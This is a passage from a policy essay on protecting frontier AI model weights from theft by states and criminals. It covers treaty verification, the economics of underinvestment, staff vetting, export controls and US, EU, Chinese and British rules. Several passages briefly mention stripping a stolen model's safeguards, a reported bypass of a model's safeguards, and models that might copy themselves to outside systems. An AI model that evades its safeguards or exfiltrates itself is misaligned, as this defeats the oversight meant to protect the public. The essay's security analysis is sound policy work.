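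Little is documented about what other governments would accept. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists stress "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on rivals remaining vulnerable to each other. That would give China a reason to oppose an American monopoly on superintelligence, though it does not commit China to giving up a monopoly of its own. China has published plans to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the European Commission said in 2025 that it wanted Europe to become a global leader too. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove that danger.

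### Why a treaty needs secure weights

Most proposed agreements limit computing power because it is easier to count than ideas. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI systems. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain and security features in the chips.

A cap on training would not prevent the use of a stolen model, because the thief never has to train it. A cap on running models would limit how widely the thief could use the copy, but would not stop them from using it. A user ran Kimi K3 on sixteen chips. China has the equivalent of about two million, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.999% of them to be sure that nobody was running a stolen copy on sixteen.

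A freeze on development would also make theft more rewarding. At present, a stolen model loses its value within months as better ones appear. If all sides stopped training better models, a stolen model would stay at the frontier for as long as the freeze lasted. Spending years copying a model through a tight cap on outgoing data makes no sense in a race, but it might be worthwhile during a long freeze.

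A state that held a stolen copy of a model's weights could leave an agreement with its rivals from a much better starting point. Each side would therefore want to know that the other's weights were safe, including from criminals and countries outside the agreement. Rivals might both benefit from sharing some defensive techniques, even though each would still want to break into the other's systems.

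### Inspection without giving secrets away

Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, and what they see may help them steal. Katzke and Futerman take this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that it is why arms control is rare. The problem is worst when military and civilian uses look alike and when the technology is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces.

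By that standard, AI in general is a very poor candidate for a treaty. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence because they expect a project to build it to need the largest data centres and to be distinct from most civilian work. Two years later, this looks doubtful. Companies train their commercial models in the largest data centres, and as MIRI observes, a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. Inspectors could easily find the data centre but would have trouble telling which kind of project it was running.

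Strict security makes foreign inspectors' work harder, because the SL5 Standard aims to keep out foreign visitors with measuring equipment.

Some checks reveal less than others. Large data centres are already visible to satellites, so counting them gives away little. Inspectors might also verify the number and location of chips without seeing any weights, or rely on signed records from the chips of how much computation they had done. But both sides would have to trust those chips, and American companies design most of them. China's commerce ministry already accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power, and would probably say the same of a treaty that relied on American chip designers to enforce it.

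Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that even a national project meant to win the race should include a team that develops verification technology. This is a sensible precaution because leaders who decide halfway through that the race is too dangerous cannot stop safely unless they can check that their rivals have stopped too. They will not have time to invent ways to check at that point.

### Sharing or publishing the model

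Some writers go further and propose a single international project. Its members would own the model jointly, so they would not need to steal it. But people from rival countries would need access to the same weights, while the strictest protection for research secrets requires everyone with access to hold a clearance from one country. The members would also have to agree on who could use the finished system, and for what. If one member copied the weights and left, the others would face the kind of competition they had joined the project to avoid.

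Publishing a model's weights removes the reason to steal them. Several Chinese developers already do this, and Arnold notes that it makes their progress easier for foreigners to follow. Publishing suits a country that is slightly behind, because it gives up little military advantage and weakens the leader's hold on customers. If the model could do serious harm, however, publishing gives criminals the same access as governments, and nobody can take the weights back. It also doesn't prevent tampering before the release. Publishing is therefore a reasonable response to theft for models whose abilities are already widely available, but a bad one for the few whose theft would matter most.

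## Who would bear the harm of a theft, and who bears the cost of preventing it?

A developer decides how well to guard its model, but most of the people a theft could hurt have no say. Security measures also burden people other than the developer, especially its staff and foreign-born researchers.

### What one stolen model would do

If a foreign intelligence agency secretly copied the weights of a closed frontier model, the developer would still have the model, its chips and its customers. The thief would also have to pay to run the copy, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out. If models use ever more computing power to work out each answer, serving the copy on a large scale could cost far more than the training the thief avoided. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting weights while a model runs, therefore overstates the harm when it says that a competitor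 could serve such a copy at negligible marginal cost and eliminate the developer's advantage entirely.

A company with a stolen copy could undercut the developer, because it would have no training costs to recover. An intelligence agency that used the copy only for its own work would not take any of the developer's customers, so the developer might lose very little money from a theft that did great damage to other people.

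The developer's home state would lose some of its lead and might have the model used against it in cyberattacks or military planning. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026 because it feared that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit them. Such restrictions would not stop anyone from using a stolen copy.

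The thief could also use the model against countries that had nothing to do with its development. A small state without a frontier developer has no authority over the company that lost the weights and may have few engineers who can repair its systems before an attack.

For the general public, the main danger is that someone removes the model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares stolen closed weights to open-weight models, but warns that the stolen ones might come without any of the usual mitigations. Thieves would also lack the legal, commercial and reputational reasons that developers have to be careful. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI misuse, said he thinks people willing to steal a model are unlikely to follow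 its developer's safety plans.

An intelligence agency would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, so criminals might never get it. But hackers have broken into even the NSA, as Ladish notes, and someone could steal the model from the agency.

Customers of the original model might also be harmed. Bengio and colleagues say attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A thief with an exact copy could practise getting around the safeguards in private, then use the same methods on the version the developer still sells.

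Some of these harms have already occurred with open-weight models, while others are conjecture.

| Possible harm | Evidence from AI models so far | What is conjecture about a stolen frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of safeguards | Ladish's group removed them from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars | How much harm people would do with a far more capable model |
| Hacking | Britain's cybersecurity agency has seen attackers use cheap open-weight models | How many more attacks would succeed |
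| Loss of control over copies | Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded | Whether a state's secret copy would spread |
| Biological weapons | Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that a model would help novices | Whether anyone would use a stolen model to build a weapon |
| Military advantage for the thief | No clear public case | Nearly all of it |

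The evidence is strongest that a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. Evidence about how much damage would result is much weaker, because no thief is yet known to have obtained a closed frontier model.

### Who might gain from wider access

Some people might benefit if a stolen model became public. Bengio and colleagues describe how open weights help people who could never afford to train a model. Developers in poorer countries can adapt an open model to a minority language, and a clinic can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a foreign company. Independent researchers can look for flaws that the original developer missed.

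A secret theft would not benefit the public, because only the thief gets the weights. If the thief published them, the public would get the model perhaps four to eight months before comparable open-weight models appeared. People would benefit from the early access, but a serious attack during those months could do permanent damage. High running costs would reduce both the benefit and the danger, since people with few chips could make little use of the model.

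Rival states could gain more. A government that feared an American monopoly on advanced AI might feel safer with a copy, and some countries outside the rivalry might prefer two powerful owners to one. Whether the world would be better off depends largely on what the model can do. For models too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk, but a state is unlikely to mount a top-priority operation to steal a model that weak.

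### Why a company may protect too little

Economists call harm that a decision imposes on other people a negative externality. A company that considers only its own losses will tend to spend too little on preventing a theft that mostly hurts others.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a theft would cost the company $5 billion and would cost everyone together, including the company, $50 billion. A security programme costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%. The expected benefit is the reduction in the chance of theft multiplied by the loss:

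- For the company: 0.05 × $5 billion = $0.25 billion a year
- For everyone together: 0.05 × $50 billion = $2.5 billion a year

The company would decline the programme because it would spend $1 billion to save $0.25 billion. The programme would be worthwhile for society, which would save $2.5 billion for the same $1 billion. Better technology alone would not change the company's decision, because even a programme that eliminated the risk would save it only $0.5 billion a year. The original programme would pay for itself only if the company expected to lose at least $20 billion from a theft.

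Strong security may cost much more than $1 billion. In the 2024 talk, Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, and a third of that is about $13 billion. At that price, the same reduction in risk would be worthwhile only if a theft cost society more than $260 billion. Ladish stressed that the guess was rough, and much of the cost of security does not scale with a company's computing bill. Still, a security measure can be too expensive to justify even when a theft would cause large external harm.

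The companies' behaviour fits the argument fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic have put considerable effort into stopping criminals, who could take their customers or demand a ransom, but are still far from being able to stop states. A shortage of cash does not explain this in Anthropic's case, because the company has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

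But there are other explanations. Defences against states take years to build, and Bengio and colleagues note that companies lack the classified intelligence governments have about attackers. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance among possible AI security projects, partly because these could pay for measures that no single company could justify commercially.

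Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The length of the investors' section is poor evidence of what Anthropic's leaders care about, because securities law requires companies to warn investors. But Chakravorti does identify a gap in what the law makes companies disclose. The same gap appears in the example, where investors learn about the $5 billion but nobody has to add up the other $45 billion.

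### Competition, reputation, insurance and liability

The example leaves out several pressures on a real company, some of which would make it spend more on security and others less.

Competition often makes the problem worse. Suppose the programme also slows the company's research, so that it loses $0.5 billion a year in profit to a rival. The programme now costs the company $1.5 billion, but it still costs society about $1 billion, because the rival gains most of what the company loses. Ladish calls the result a "tragedy of the commons", in which the companies that spend most on security fall behind those that spend less.

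Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that additional safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company even if its rivals do not, but will adopt its other proposals for slowing AI development only if the whole industry does.

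Competition can also reward security, since banks and governments prefer suppliers they trust. But these customers care most about their own data, and a company can protect that data well while leaving its model weights exposed to theft by a state.

One company's security may also divert a thief to another company. If half of the thefts that the programme prevents happen instead at a rival with an equally good model, the benefit to society falls from $2.5 billion to $1.25 billion, and the programme is only barely worthwhile. Society gains much more when all the leading developers improve their security together.

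Concern for its reputation is the best reason to think a company might protect its models well enough. In the example, a theft costs the company $5 billion directly, so the programme would pay for itself only if damage to the company's reputation added $15 billion on average. If every theft became public, a company worth $1 trillion would need to lose only 1.5% of its value. If only one theft in five became public, it would need to lose $75 billion, or 7.5%, each time one did. A very valuable company might well lose that much after a public theft of its best model.

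A company can also protect its reputation by keeping a theft quiet. Some of the damage would fall on its competitors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could affect its business even if its own models were not to blame. Each company therefore depends on the others' security but has little control over it.

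Insurance does not solve the problem either. A fair premium to cover the company's own $5 billion loss would be $0.5 billion a year at a 10% risk and $0.25 billion at 5%. The security programme would therefore save the company $0.25 billion a year in premiums, the same amount it would save in expected losses without insurance. If the insurer could not tell how good the security was, it would charge the same premium either way, and the company would have even less reason to improve.

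Insurers can still help by inspecting their customers and requiring basic precautions, but they are less useful for the largest losses. Anthropic warns in its filing that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, EconoTimes reports.

Liability would address the problem more directly. If the company expected to compensate other people for a third of their $45 billion in losses, its total expected loss would reach $20 billion and the programme would break even. But victims would have to show that a stolen model caused their losses and that the company's carelessness made the theft possible. A foreign agency would hide both the theft and its use of the model. The losses could also exceed the company's assets, and bankruptcy would then limit what it paid.

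The argument that companies underinvest in security is strong when a state would steal a model in secret and use it against others. It is weaker when a competitor would steal the model and the theft would be public, because that would directly hurt the company's sales and share price. How far governments should use laws or subsidies to shift the cost of security is a separate question.

### Working under suspicion

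Employees bear much of the burden of security. Strict compartmentalisation slows their research, and physical restrictions are already in place. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Constantin. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

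Anthropic has hired people from the American intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff. It has good reason to, since it says in its filing that people using false identities have applied for jobs there. It also warns that states or competitors could put pressure on employees after they join, which a background check at hiring would not reveal. But monitoring that can detect a spy can also detect an employee collecting evidence of dangerous practices for a regulator. Without separate protection for such employees, tighter security may discourage them from speaking up.

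Vetting can put employees at risk. Applicants for American security clearances have to disclose debts, past relationships and foreign contacts. Ladish recalls that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million such records from the US government. Under the draft SL5 Standard, developers would collect similar information about all their staff. A company that cannot keep out a foreign intelligence agency would then hold a list of its employees' weaknesses, which the agency could use to recruit them as spies.

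Preventing theft burdens foreign-born researchers more than their colleagues. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer who worked at OpenAI for allegedly planting a recording device in the company's headquarters (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, 2026). He had lived in the United States for more than a decade. Prosecutors had not charged him with foreign espionage, and the government had not said whether he was acting for another country (Slashdot, *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies*, 2026). The arrest still started a fierce debate about the industry's foreign employees as a group.

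Some American politicians want restrictions based on nationality. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee urged the government to limit Chinese nationals' access to US national laboratories. They cited more than 5,000 visits in one financial year and argued that Chinese intelligence law made the visitors a security risk. The concern has some basis, because a government can threaten visitors' relatives who live under its control, but the number of visits does not show how many visitors stole anything.

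The Commerce Department's restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 required Anthropic to get a licence before giving the models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. American customers therefore lost access too, as did any organisations using the models to repair their software.

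The Commerce Department later withdrew the restrictions, including those on foreign staff, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The episode may still have lasting effects. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that this kind of regulation has a "chilling effect" on research and that foreign customers might turn to models made in their own countries. American security would then burden companies in allied countries, which would use worse models or build their own.

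Excluding foreigners could also damage the lead that security is supposed to protect. For every 30 Chinese researchers who worked on AI in the United States in 2025, one researcher in China had moved the other way, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), so the United States has far more to lose if researchers stop moving. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, while the American government has made it harder for companies to hire from abroad. Simon (2026), in a policy brief for the Quincy Institute, calls broad exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" and would restrict access only in clearly defined sensitive areas.

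Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, likewise favour vetting individuals according to risk. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 foreign researchers, two of whom work for a hostile state. A ban on foreign researchers removes both spies and 998 honest people. If individual vetting catches half of the spies and wrongly rejects 2% of everyone else, it removes about 20 honest people but leaves one spy in place. A government might still prefer the ban if it thought a single spy could take the whole model. However, the hostile state can recruit citizens instead, and a developer with strong internal controls can limit what any one employee could steal.

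### Fewer outsiders and more powerful insiders

Strong security limits how many people can examine a model or decide how to use it. The simplest way for a developer to make its best model easier to protect is to keep it for internal use. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), stealing such a model is probably no easier, and possibly harder, than stealing one that the public can use. But customers, journalists and independent researchers cannot test an internal model, and they may not know it exists.

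The people who remain in control can be very few. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. This limits the founders' power, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

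Security makes this arrangement matter more, though it did not create it. If a company sells its best model, millions of people share the benefits and can tell each other about its faults. If the company isolates the model, a small group decides whether to use it for medical research, for automating the company's own work or for gaining influence over competitors and politicians. Government control would move this power elsewhere without necessarily spreading it, and the power could be abused even if nobody ever stole the model. Ladish supports heavy government involvement in security but fears exclusive government control of such a powerful technology, because governments have often abused their powers.

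Supporters of strict security can reply that secrecy from rivals does not require secrecy from everyone. Developers can clear a few independent inspectors, give them access inside the secure facility, and let them publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that outsiders can learn a good deal this way. The people Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance.

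Hastings-Woodhouse describes further safeguards for a secret government project. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe and another would manage it, so that neither would assess its own work. Internal auditors would check both. Technical staff could object to a decision through a representative who kept their names secret, and the process would have to resolve the dispute rather than just record it. This would partly answer Kantrowitz's objection that dissenters inside a secret project have nowhere to appeal.

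Inspectors add some risk of theft, but it can be small. If 20 people can reach the weights, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them each year, the total risk is about 2% a year. Adding ten inspectors with the same access would raise it to about 3%. The real increase should be much smaller, because most inspectors could work through software that lets them query and test the model without copying it.

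A more serious limitation is that the public has to trust the inspectors. Readers of METR's assessment, for example, cannot check it against the evidence that Anthropic redacted. A company or government that chooses its inspectors, grants their clearances and approves their reports can replace inspectors who cause trouble. Those who depend on their host for future access may soften their criticism even if nobody asks them to.

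Inspection also does little to spread power. An inspector can establish that a model is secure and behaves as intended, but the seven founders or a handful of officials will still decide what it is for.

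## What can governments require or provide?

A government can restrict who may receive AI models, supply help that companies cannot buy, or require developers to protect their models. So far, American and European lawmakers have mostly required developers to write and follow security plans. As of December 2026, no American or European law in force clearly requires a developer to protect its model weights against a foreign state.

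| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| Duty | Publish a plan for securing weights and follow it | The same, described "in detail" | Set a security goal and meet it with listed measures or equivalents |
| Attackers named | "Internal or external parties" | The same | Non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors" |
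| Time allowed to report a theft | 15 days, but only if it causes death or injury | 72 hours, again depending on what results from it | Five days |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California and New York

Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have a duty to protect weights. SB 53's duties on weights are already in effect, according to the National Law Review. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not specify a class of attacker or a level of protection. A company can be fined for breaking its own plan, which makes previously voluntary promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic's statement that its protections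 are not meant to stop the most capable states is compatible with SB 53.

SB 53's reporting rule counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign agency that copied a model and used it quietly would probably cause no traceable injury, so the developer might never have to report the theft to California. The definition in the New York State Senate's bill also depends on the theft's results.

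SB 53 bars a company from retaliating when staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks tell the state attorney general or a federal authority that the company has broken the law. An engineer on another team who noticed the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the largest fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. But New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and demand further reports. The office could demand much more information about weight security without a new law. This power may matter more than the fines.

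Fines of this size would not change a large company's decision. In the earlier invented example, a company would have to spend $1 billion a year on security to save $0.25 billion. A government would have to add $0.75 billion a year in expected penalties to make the programme financially worthwhile for the company. At $1 million per fine, it would have to punish 750 violations a year.

### The European code

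The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give those models adequate cybersecurity protection. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

A developer that signs the code has to name the attackers its defences are meant to stop, taking account of its models' current and likely future capabilities. This passage of the code doesn't mention states, but a developer that publicly warns of foreign spies would find it hard to argue that they are not "expected" attackers.

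The code's measures are far more specific than anything in the American laws. Developers who follow it keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt stored copies, check at least every six months who has access, and limit how fast data can leave through software with access to the weights. They also check the backgrounds of people who could read or change unreleased weights, look for signs of tampering in training data, and confine models that might try to copy themselves to outside systems. Most of these measures resemble RAND's SL2 and SL3. The code has nothing like the separate sites and hardware limits of SL4, so a company could follow all of it and still be exposed to an ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence agency.

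A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is sensible, since a thief could download the better model for free. Open models are four to eight months behind the frontier, so the duty to protect any particular model may last less than a year.

Each developer must explain in a report to the Commission's AI Office how its security measures meet its goal, and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's study. The developer may redact this report only where national security law requires it. The AI Office can therefore learn things that Anthropic, for example, blacked out in its public risk report. The office will also hold descriptions of several leading developers' defences, which would make it a good target for spies.

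According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since 2 August 2026, and can request information, access to models and recalls. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.5 billion. A 50% chance of that fine each year would add an expected annual cost of $0.75 billion, the amount missing in the example.

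### China and Britain

China appears to have no public rule setting a standard for protecting model weights. Its 2023 measures on generative AI services deal mainly with content, training data and users' rights. The national AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 lists theft and alteration of a model's parameters among the risks, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. Chinese officials have paid more attention to the risk that people will reveal secrets. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for this reason.

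Britain also relies on guidance to protect AI models. Under its voluntary code for AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, developers should identify and protect their models along with their other assets. Britain has gone further than the United States on data centres, which it designated as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes a general framework for assessing an organisation's security, and the University of Bristol has worked on applying it to an AI supercomputer.

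### Why there is no finished standard

A law requiring "adequate" security has little meaning until someone defines the term. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and found no standard written specifically for AI data centres. It proposed creating one that starts with current good practice, then adding levels until meeting the standard would protect against capable states. Governments could then require a given level from their suppliers, and insurers could check which level a customer meets before setting a premium.

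Existing security standards fit AI training badly. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) compared several widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only for training. Most security tools inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but most traffic in a training cluster passes between chips inside the network, too fast for ordinary inspection tools to handle. The small controllers that let engineers restart or update machines remotely are another weakness, because an intruder who reached them could take over much of the cluster.

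FAI also found that the standards neglect checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training so they can resume after a fault. A 90-day run that saved one every six hours would produce 360. A developer that guards only the final file leaves these copies unprotected, and the later ones may be nearly as good as the finished model.

Work to fill these gaps has begun. At a NIST (2026) workshop on 22 and 23 July, Lisa Thiergart presented the SL5 Task Force's overlay and Jair Aguirre of RAND presented a standard for SL3. Luis Cosio, also from the SL5 group, spoke on adapting the American rules for secure rooms to AI data centres. The programme also included a framework from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

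An SL3 standard may be more useful than an SL5 standard in the next two years, because OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough to SL3 that a regulator could soon require it. None of this work has yet produced a finished official standard. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, but a year later nobody had produced the standards for them, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

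### What export licences can and cannot do

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that put model weights under export control for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and 18 allied countries. The rule did not cover open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with the countries it had placed in lower tiers.

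Export licensing can help prevent careless transfers by developers, but it does little against hackers, who will not apply for a licence. A government could refuse to let a company store its weights in a poorly guarded foreign data centre, or allow it only if the site met a security standard. Export controls could also help prosecutors. The espionage charges against Linwei Ding failed because they required proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government. A charge of wilfully exporting controlled weights without a licence would not require that proof.

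The 2026 US government order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concerned foreigners' use of the models. It did not move the weights, so it made them no harder to steal. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after releasing the models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

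Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the way the company had responded to problems with the release. Anthropic's account is better documented because the government has published much less of its reasoning, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in defending its product.

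Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order was hard to apply selectively because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality when they logged in. Greenberg Traurig also notes that many requests come from other companies' software, with no person logging in.

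The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after what CyberScoop describes as weeks of negotiation. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and to tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards. The government therefore obtained some useful cooperation in 18 days, but none of it directly protects the weights. Losing lawful access, even briefly, also makes theft more attractive.

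### Intelligence, vetting and test attacks

An intelligence agency can recognise links between attacks that a company cannot. An intrusion that looks like the work of one hacker may use the same tools as an attack on a defence contractor the month before. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a 2023 break-in to its forum because it had judged that the intruder was acting alone. An agency might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have had more attacks to compare the break-in with.

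Sharing information is also fairly cheap. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, and few other projects did well on both lists. However, its legal basis in the United States is insecure. A 2015 law shields companies from liability when they share information about attacks, but it lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only to 30 September 2026. Company lawyers are unlikely to approve a permanent arrangement that depends on such short extensions.

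According to the American Security Project, the United States does not federally require background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre because it has not designated these sites as a separate critical infrastructure sector. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that federal agencies develop a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already requires background checks for people who work at privately owned nuclear plants. Government screeners could consult records that companies cannot, which would remove one of the SL5 Task Force's main doubts about private vetting. But they could also exclude people for political reasons, so rejected applicants would need a way to appeal.

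Nevo also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, with the owners' defences running as normal. The testers would use previously unknown software flaws, break into buildings, deceive staff and test what a rogue employee could do with real passwords. Commercial testers cannot legally or practically do all of this. Such tests would be the best available evidence of whether a company had reached SL4, far better than the kind of outside rating Anthropic disputed.

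If a government agency uses an undisclosed security flaw to test a company's defenses, it has to reveal the flaw so the company can fix it, and then can't use it against a foreign target. Agencies may therefore keep their best methods out of the tests. Passing would then show only that a company could stop the methods its government was willing to reveal.

Governments may also have to protect data centres from physical attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. No legal framework defines the American government's obligations to privately owned American data centres abroad. A developer that puts its computing power there may have no protection from missiles, even if its digital defences are excellent.

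### The proposed sprint

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, proposes combining these kinds of help into a national programme lasting two or three years. The White House would coordinate the programme, which would aim to make SL5 available when needed without requiring companies to adopt SL5 at once.

The software work would start with audits of the programs AI companies rely on. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would then develop automatic ways to rewrite insecure code and prove that important components behave as specified. For hardware, the government would release some of its own techniques for resisting tampering and fund research on chips that leak fewer signals. Nevo suggests the government might also stockpile critical components, much as it stores oil in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

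The largest project is a secure data centre. The government would first study whether it could convert an existing site, then build small pilot centres that only run finished models. These could house a model found to be dangerous after training. A full-scale SL5 site would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own it and companies would help operate it, as they do at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

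Nevo argues for starting now because preparation takes years and the need may appear suddenly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose preparation costs $5 billion and cuts the time needed to reach SL5 from three years to six months. Suppose SL5 would also halve a 10% yearly chance of theft, and losing a truly dangerous model would cost society $500 billion. Each year of delay then costs 0.05 × $500 billion, or $25 billion, so the two and a half years saved are worth $62.5 billion. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of ever needing SL5 is above 5 / 62.5, or 8%. Most people who take the earlier arguments about AI research seriously would put the chance higher.

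The calculation supports research, pilots and staff screening more strongly than the full-scale site, which costs several times as much and could be obsolete before anyone needs it. Nevo proposes a study, then a pilot, then construction, so the government could stop after the cheaper steps. Nevo says that developing these tools does not in itself slow AI progress. That is mostly true of research at DARPA, but less true of a programme that needs the same chips and security engineers as the companies.

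### Cost, capture and control

Security is only part of the price of a secure data centre. The rest pays for a site that does useful work and would be expensive anyway. If security added a fifth to the cost of a $30 billion site, the extra cost would be $6 billion, or $1.2 billion a year over five years. In the earlier example, halving the risk of theft was worth $2.5 billion a year to society. On those figures, the site would be a good investment, provided that developers kept their most valuable models there. The American Security Project estimates that cyber and physical defences for AI data centres need only $2 billion in additional spending by 2030, but that estimate is for ordinary security baselines, not SL5.

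Public funding is easier to justify when it helps every developer at once, as with secure chip designs, or when it protects against harms that fall mainly on people other than the developer. A developer that can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors does not need a subsidy for its login systems.

Large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards, and hopes it will become a basis for industry-wide rules. The companies know the subject best, but they would benefit from a scale on which most of their own failures looked minor. Advisers have interests too. The study by Gekker and colleagues recommends writing specifications for test attacks, and Irregular, whose staff helped to lead the study, sells attacks of that kind. A regulator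 can limit this problem by hiring its own experts and publishing the reasons for each requirement.

Current laws place little burden on small developers. California's legislature wrote SB 53 to spare companies behind the frontier, New York exempts universities, and the EU code lets smaller firms file shorter reports. A future SL4 requirement would burden small developers more. If the hundred security staff RAND recommends cost $400,000 each per year, the team would cost $40 million, which is 8% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million and 0.1% for one with $40 billion.

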